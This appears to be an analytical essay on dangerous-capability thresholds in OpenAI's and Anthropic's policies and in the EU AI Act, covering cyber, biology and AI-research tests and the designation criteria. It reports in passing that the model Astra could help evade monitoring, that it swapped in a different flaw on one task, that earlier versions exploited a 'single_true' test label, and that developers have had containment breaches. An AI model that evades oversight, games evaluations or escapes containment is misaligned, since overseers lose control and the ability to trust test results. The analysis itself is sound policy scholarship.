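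A company can still change the definition. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold, saying the new wording would better match the threat it was worried about. The old threshold required a model to give significant help to people developing new weapons, and the new one requires it to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that this is harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. He is right that it is strictly harder, since any model that can replace a leading specialist would also be a significant help, but a model could help a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic may also be right that scarce expertise is the main barrier. But a company that redefines a threshold as its models get closer to it should publish how the latest model would have done under the old wording.

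### Hacking: a simulated network and real software

Hacking is easier to test directly than weapons-making, because a model can carry out a real attack on an isolated computer without hurting anyone. AISI tests agents on a cyber range, a simulated network where they have to carry out a 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs, and a version saved later in training completed it in six of ten.

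An agent must be very reliable to finish such a long sequence. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and a 98.4 per cent chance to finish six. A small improvement on each step can therefore double the rate of complete attacks. However, ten runs of each version are too few to compare the two with confidence. Two equally capable versions that finished nine of 20 runs between them would split those successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time.

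This uncertainty hardly matters for showing that a capability is present, because a single complete run proves that the model can carry out the attack on that network. Whether it could do the same to a real company depends on the company's defences. If nobody in the simulation is looking for intruders, the model can succeed with methods that would set off an alarm on a monitored network.

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections, so the company needed other evidence for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and it paused work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development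 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the company believed Astra had met the threshold.

On ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but this could not settle whether it met the Critical threshold, which requires a model to find new flaws. Astra was given a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it, and it had probably also seen some of the material in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled another published flaw and used that instead.

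Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's newer version of the test, which uses 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, some standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain harmful code. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

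OpenAI says it based its decision on all the evidence together, but I think these tests influenced it most. They match the definition closely, since they involved unknown flaws, hardened software and no human guidance, but they are weaker evidence for the word "many". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice-president as saying that Astra can develop attacks "across many well-protected systems", but the expert-led tests that OpenAI describes in detail cover two.

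In outside tests, Irregular tried a much wider range of challenges. Astra solved 86 of the 226, all in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may define "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does, or Astra may have had less time and fewer helpers. OpenAI is sensibly withholding the names of the products until their makers have repaired the flaws, so outsiders can't easily check and have to take the most important evidence partly on trust.

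Anthropic has no set threshold for hacking ability. It reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released, but this did not change any category in its policy. It can still restrict a model case by case, as it did with Mythos. This is more flexible than OpenAI's approach, but nobody outside Anthropic can predict what level of ability would lead to a restriction.

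A public institute may also report its findings without judging how dangerous a model is. In the Astra system card, AISI reports that the model has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but makes no claim about whether it would do so. AISI ran out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent. OpenAI itself decided what level of danger the model had reached.

### Biology: written tests and a laboratory trial

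OpenAI used four written tests to decide whether Astra had reached High in biology. In the table, the adjusted scores count refusals as correct.

| Test | Astra's score | Adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
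| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four tests after the adjustment, though OpenAI thinks that models may have saturated two of those three. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, but said that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. Among participants who could use the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who couldn't. This suggests that models' high scores on written tests do not translate directly into practical help.

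The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the true effect of the models could be anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, which would nearly double the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

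Conclusions about later models are even harder to draw. Those models may give better advice, notice mistakes in photographs or plan the work so that a beginner makes fewer errors. Or the main obstacle may be manual skill, which better advice would improve only slowly. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it tested only one generation of models. What novices achieved with the models also depended on whether they asked useful questions and could tell good answers from bad ones.

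The trial would be more useful for judging current models if researchers repeated it with the same tasks and a new generation of models, and gave both generations the same written tests. If written scores had risen a lot while novices still did no better in the laboratory, developers would have a reason to stop using those tests to decide whether a model has reached the High threshold. If the novices had improved too, regulators could roughly estimate how much practical help a given rise in scores represents.

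For the Critical threshold, OpenAI still tries to rule the capability out. It gives the model four difficult prediction tasks, such as how changes to a protein affect its function, and Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all of them. It came closest when predicting how well altered viruses package their genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. These results are reassuring only if an expert who wanted to create a new pathogen would need the model to make such predictions. OpenAI describes the tasks as stand-ins for the relevant abilities, and an expert might use specialised software for the predictions and ask the model for help with something else. The thresholds for the three newest tasks are also preliminary. OpenAI set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

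One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. The model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Astra scored zero. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, so if the score counts correct choices, the zero may reflect the set-up more than Astra's knowledge of biology. Some earlier versions of the model, though, worked out that there was only one right answer because a label in the test software included "single_true".

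### AI research: the developer measures itself

A model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, so both companies have a threshold for it. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, or it expected a doubling, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. It would compare the pace with what it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.

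Doubling the pace means getting two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation. A year at double the pace has to deliver an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because experiments still need time and computing power.

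OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a similar but stricter test. A model crosses the threshold if it cuts the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

The cause of an acceleration is hard to establish. If a company used nine times as much computing power instead of the usual three, and algorithms improved threefold as usual, the combined increase would be 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace, without any help from AI. To separate the effects, an assessor would need to know how much computing power and how many staff the company had added, and what its agents had contributed. Nearly all of this information is inside the company.

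An outsider could look for an acceleration in capability scores instead, but it might be under way for a year before it was clear. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six months at double the pace would add about 14 points instead of seven. That seven-point difference is about as wide as the uncertainty in a single leading model's score.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold. It judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. In its February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out its earlier research threshold was becoming difficult and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release that model but thought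 that the decision process was breaking down.

OpenAI's other test results in this field are also inconclusive. Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. This was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. High depends on a model's effect on the whole company, and a model could solve most isolated faults without having that effect if researchers spent most of their time on other work. Astra also did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run the training of a leading one.

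The company that makes these judgements also bears the burden of a positive result. Anthropic plans to have at least one independent expert review its risk report once a model crosses its research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was below the threshold, this review might not happen. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, has also been able to ask for an outside review, which reduces the problem. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

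### Treating a model as dangerous to be safe

OpenAI and Anthropic handle some of this uncertainty by assuming that a dangerous capability is present. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, although it has not shown that the model would help a novice, and Anthropic treats Opus 5 as CB-1. The usual defence is that missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards that remove the danger are worthwhile as long as the harm would be more than 20 times as great as the burden of the safeguards. The harm from a weapon that could kill thousands of people would almost certainly exceed that threshold. A developer also can't wait for a laboratory trial before every release, because the next model may be out before the results are.

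One objection to precautionary labels is that they can replace measurement. Once a company has safeguards in place, a large laboratory trial is expensive and unlikely to change what the company does next. Each new model then gets the same label as the last, and the public can't tell whether the danger is growing. The safeguards can also hinder users. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. Security staff looking for flaws in their own systems are among the most likely to be affected.

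OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking ability answers this complaint well. The company took precautions on 7 August, when it only suspected that the model was Critical, and had much better evidence 25 days later. Its biology precautions have no such end point. It could set one by announcing which laboratory result would lead it to remove the High label, and by paying independent researchers to run a trial large enough to produce that result.

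Precaution also disrupts development more at the higher thresholds. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas a High label mainly means using protections that the company already has. A developer therefore has more reason to insist on proof at the Critical level, where the possible harm is greatest. In August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules.

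## What happens when the criteria disagree?

Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that turns out mediocre, while a rival uses 4 × 10^24 to train one that matches the best models on every benchmark. Under the AI Act, only the mediocre model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate the rival's model, but in both cases someone has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

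An authority could include a model that meets any one criterion, or only a model that meets them all. It could also add the results up in a weighted sum, or run cheap tests on every model and save the expensive ones for those that pass. Imagine three tests that each miss 20 per cent of the models that belong in the class and wrongly flag 10 per cent of those that don't. If their errors are independent, the rules compare like this:

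| Rule | Models that belong but escape | Models wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Accepting any one criterion catches nearly every model with high-impact capabilities, but false alarms grow with each criterion added. If six independent tests each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the models without such capabilities, together they would flag 47 per cent of them. Real criteria overlap, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so combining them would change the error rates less than this. Requiring all the criteria makes evasion easy, because a provider needs its model to fail only one.

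A weighted sum uses more of the information because a near miss still adds to the total. But, as with averages across domains, weakness in some fields can hide strength in another. A model that scores 95 in hacking and 40 in each of four other subjects averages 51, below a model that scores 60 in all five.

Running a cheap test first saves money, but it has the same effect as requiring a model to pass both tests, because a model that fails the cheap test is never given the thorough one. If each test independently misses 20 per cent of the models that have high-impact capabilities, together they miss 36 per cent. The cheap test therefore has to be lenient. If it missed only 2 per cent of high-impact models and let through 40 per cent of the others, the two tests together would miss about 22 per cent. Among 100 models, of which 20 are high-impact, about 52 would need the thorough test.

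Either of the Act's two routes is enough. For the second route, the Act gives the Commission a list of criteria in Annex XIII without assigning them weights.

### Pairing capability with safety tests

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes two triggers for the Joint Research Centre (JRC). A capability trigger would pick out models with strong general abilities, and a safety trigger would pick out those that produce harmful output or behave dangerously in tests. Vanschoren also co-wrote the JRC's capability-score study, but here he argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous.

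Every general-purpose model would go through a set of inexpensive benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated conversations. A model with low scores and no warning signs would usually need no further testing. Models above the capability threshold would go on to more expensive tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Any model meant for a high-risk field like medical diagnosis would also go through these tests, whatever its scores. Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models, because fixed tests miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

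He doesn't settle whether a model must meet both criteria. He writes that the authority could classify models "based on a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, which suggests that both are needed. But he also wants safety benchmarks to find dangerous models "regardless of their general intelligence", which suggests that one is enough.

If a model had to both score highly on capability benchmarks and fail safety tests to count as high-impact, a leading model could stay out of the class by refusing harmful requests. Refusals are easy to remove from a model with public weights, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss. If meeting either criterion were enough, the class might become very large. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that try to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A weak model may agree to explain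 how to make a weapon and then give useless instructions, so its failure to refuse is poor evidence of danger. Safety tests are therefore better suited to selecting extra models for closer examination than to exempting capable ones.

The two triggers also overlap. Vanschoren's list of tests for loss of control includes METR's time horizon, which measures what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave.

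### Capability against compute

The best argument for using training compute as a criterion is still that a developer knows the figure before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses having providers notify the authority when they commit resources to pre-training. A provider also can't lower the figure by making the model underperform.

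Erben and colleagues describe two ways of estimating a model's training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually achieve. The second uses the model's size and the amount of training data, commonly assuming about six operations per parameter per token. By this method, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The methods can be used to check each other, but both can be disputed. For example, some models use only part of their network for each token. If only 20 billion of the 200 billion parameters were active at a time, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10^24.

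The case against using compute as a criterion is that its relation to capability keeps changing. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes this to greater efficiency, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Run-time compute, which the threshold does not count, is another cause.

Distillation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of training text. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 30 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, even though the small model has learned from one that may have taken fifty times as much compute to train.

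A fixed compute threshold also becomes inaccurate in two opposite ways over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, so a model with that capability can be trained without triggering the presumption. Meanwhile, leading developers train with more and more compute, so a model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without being close to the most advanced. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering equally dangerous models, but raise it to cover only "the most advanced" ones.

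Most political pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the proposed Omnibus missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold". These firms and governments have an interest in fewer duties, but independent experts such as Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

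Outsiders can't tell exactly how many models have passed 10^25 FLOP, because many developers don't publish their training compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). If that was right, the presumption of high-impact capabilities now covers many models that are not among the most advanced.

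Compute is still useful for deciding which providers must notify the Commission and which providers' models the Commission should test. Using compute to make the final decision is much harder to defend once test results contradict it.

### Counting users

Annex XIII also includes two criteria about reach, neither of which makes designation automatic. Point (f) is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users.

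Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, explain why a model's wide use might matter even if its capabilities are unremarkable. A slight political bias that hardly matters in one conversation could shift public opinion across millions of them. They think such harms are probably less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but are almost certainly happening already.

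Reach here means the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only read an article the model wrote, since otherwise almost every internet user would count. Under this proposal, companies would report how many registered users, or unique internet addresses, sent the model more than a set number of requests each month. Surveys wouldn't work because few people know which version of a model they are using. Downloads and social media mentions measure popularity rather than use, and would be easy to inflate.

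Users are harder to count when they reach the model through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use it, because one API customer might run an app with five million users. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the app's operator report its users too, and would accept some double counting. They leave open whether the Act allows the authority to demand such reports. Counting each version separately also creates a loophole, because a provider with 20 million users could split them among four nearly identical versions and report about five million for each.

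Reach fits awkwardly with the rest of the law. Recital 111 treats significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, whereas the definition in Article 3 covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. A slight bias in a popular but ordinary chatbot isn't specific to those capabilities. Some of the duties that follow are also the wrong ones, since protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't reduce bias. Röttger and colleagues think most of the other duties could apply to reach, and suggest reach only as one criterion among several. Reach seems most useful for deciding close cases.

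### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in what is missing. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk that somebody uses the models to make a biological weapon. But they conclude that the Act probably doesn't require this at present.

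Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based these subjective judgements on the model's documentation and ran no tests. They also cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real risk.

The criteria in Annex XIII point in different directions:

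| Point in Annex XIII | ESM3 | Case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion, depending on the version | Moderate for the largest |
| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens | Moderate: a lot for biology, little beside leading language models |
| (c) Training compute | About 10^24 FLOP for the largest version | Weak: a tenth of the threshold |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Proteins | Strong: the Annex gives "biological sequences" as an example |
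| (e) Capabilities | Among the best at protein design, and does several such tasks with little retraining | Strong within biology, weak elsewhere |
| (f) Business users | Uncertain | Unclear |
| (g) End-users | Uncertain, since people can run the smallest version on their own machines | Unclear |

Qureshi and colleagues overstate the compute used to train the smallest version. They put it at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which they say is ten times the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, 10^23. But at six operations per parameter per token, training 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the indicator. The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, if that version went through the data a little more than twice.

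This weakens their argument, because much of it rests on the smallest version, which anyone can download. The largest version, trained with the most compute, is available only through its provider's service, which has safety filters. The version that is easiest to misuse was therefore trained with little compute.

A more basic objection is that ESM3 may not be a general-purpose model, in which case it can't belong to the class however it scores on the Annex XIII criteria. ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language, so it doesn't fit the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines also exclude models for playing chess or modelling physical systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a specialised model isn't general-purpose even if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

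The reply is that the guidelines aren't binding. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, should count as showing significant generality. ESM3 fits this description, and its tasks are distinct even though they all concern proteins. But Recital 99 gives models that handle text, audio, images or video as its examples, and if many tasks in one field were enough, a good chess program that also teaches, annotates games and sets puzzles might qualify too. The narrower reading of generality seems more natural.

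If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 can't write essays or repair software, as those models can. But point (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", so the Commission could compare ESM3 with other protein models. This reading would explain why point (d) mentions biological sequences, though it might also mean that the leading model in every specialised field has high-impact capabilities.

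Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or revise its guidelines to recognise generality within one field. Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that isn't general-purpose. Other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act, could cover such models. Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. That would be quick, but a provider could challenge the designation in court with a good chance of success. A law written for biological tools would take longer, but it could regulate them by what they can do with proteins, whether or not they are general-purpose.

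### A moving line or a fixed one?

ESM3 might be dangerous without being among the most advanced general-purpose models. A chatbot can end up in the same position as it gets older, because Article 3 compares it with the most advanced models currently available. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls this the "moving target problem".

If the class covered every model within ten points of the top score on Epoch AI's index, and that score kept rising by 14 points a year, a model that held the top score would leave the class about eight and a half months later. Anyone who could have used it to help attack a hospital network before then could still do so.

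In its published answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission defends a moving threshold mainly by arguing that the most advanced models at any time may pose new risks because they push the state of the art. Nobody has yet seen what people will do with them, whereas older models have a record. A moving threshold also keeps the number of models covered manageable. Regulating an old model achieves less once stronger ones are on the market, because an attacker would choose a stronger one and defenders may already have fixed the flaws the old model could find.

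The last argument works only if the newer models are as easy to misuse as the older one. If their providers have added safeguards because the law requires it, an attacker's best choice is the older model, to which those duties don't apply. Defences also improve at different speeds. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but the release of a better AI model doesn't make people resistant to a new virus.

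A fixed threshold would track how dangerous a model is. It would also be more predictable for providers, who could tell before training whether a planned model was likely to cross it. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a fixed threshold for large online platforms, at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a platform above it stays covered however large its rivals become. For AI models, though, a fixed threshold would cover more models every year, eventually including ordinary products from small companies. The authority would also have to establish the point at which models become dangerous, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's difficulties with their own thresholds suggest that this is hard.

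The Act currently combines relative and absolute standards. Its definition of high-impact capabilities shifts as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so older models above it are still presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, every model between the two figures would lose the presumption, regardless of its capabilities. The Commission could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to new models. Or it could use a relative standard to admit models to the class and an absolute one to release them, keeping older models in until tests showed that they no longer added to a serious danger.

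Hacker and colleagues would go further and separate two questions that the Act combines: which risks are systemic, and which providers have duties. Lawmakers could still limit the duties to models above a certain capability or compute budget, to companies above a certain size, or to models released after a given date. They would then be openly sparing small firms or saving enforcement effort, without implying that other models can't do large-scale harm. As an example of such harm, Hacker and colleagues cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to make sexual pictures of others without their consent.

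### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Lawyers also disagree about whether a model with high-impact capabilities automatically belongs to the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51, a model "shall be classified" there if it meets any of the conditions, and having those capabilities is one of them. The literal reading, that these capabilities are enough, appears in the abstract of the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues and in Recital 111.

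Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as a systemic risk. Otherwise, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would count as one even though it posed no such risk. In their view, the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it, which means the risk must be significant, able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and specific to high-impact capabilities.

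They consider three meanings of "specific":

- The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or spread disinformation.
- The risk is much greater in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if new models gave attackers considerably more of it.
- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if older ones share them. This would include large-scale discrimination and false information.

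The paper favors the broadest meaning but concludes that the law supports the middle one, which fits the Act's general definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The middle meaning also brings back the moving line, because a danger that is equally great in old and new models isn't specific to the new ones and so doesn't count as systemic, however serious it is.

Article 52 points to a compromise. It lets a provider argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk although it has high-impact capabilities. This supports Hacker and colleagues' view that a model can have such capabilities without presenting systemic risk, but it also puts the burden of proof on the provider. The most natural reading is that high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model as presenting systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise.

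If the Commission had to prove a systemic risk in every case, it would need results from expensive tests for particular dangers before it could require providers to run those tests. Similarly, a provider that left the class because of its near-perfect safeguards would lose the legal duty that gave it a reason to maintain them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the Commission must prove a systemic risk.

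### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has given the criteria little priority. An internal document from February 2026, described by Bertuzzi in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, listed the criteria for designating models among the items to set aside. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the review of the compute threshold was a priority, but it was unclear whether the other items would have to wait beyond 2026. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold.

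The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Just before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A team of that size can't run every available test on every borderline model, which is a practical argument for screening that takes little staff time.

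Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first requests for information in August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission didn't name the recipients.

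The scientific panel, appointed in June, advises the AI Office on how to classify models. The European Commission lists among its members Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who helped write the JRC's studies on capability scores and on categorising models. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it then contributed questions to requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case of a model breaching containment and what they had changed afterwards.

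At its regular meeting on 23 November, the panel heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions and discussed its own work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no decision to designate a model under Annex XIII. Its published work so far has dealt mainly with large developers whose models were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it has had little need to say how it would weigh the other criteria.
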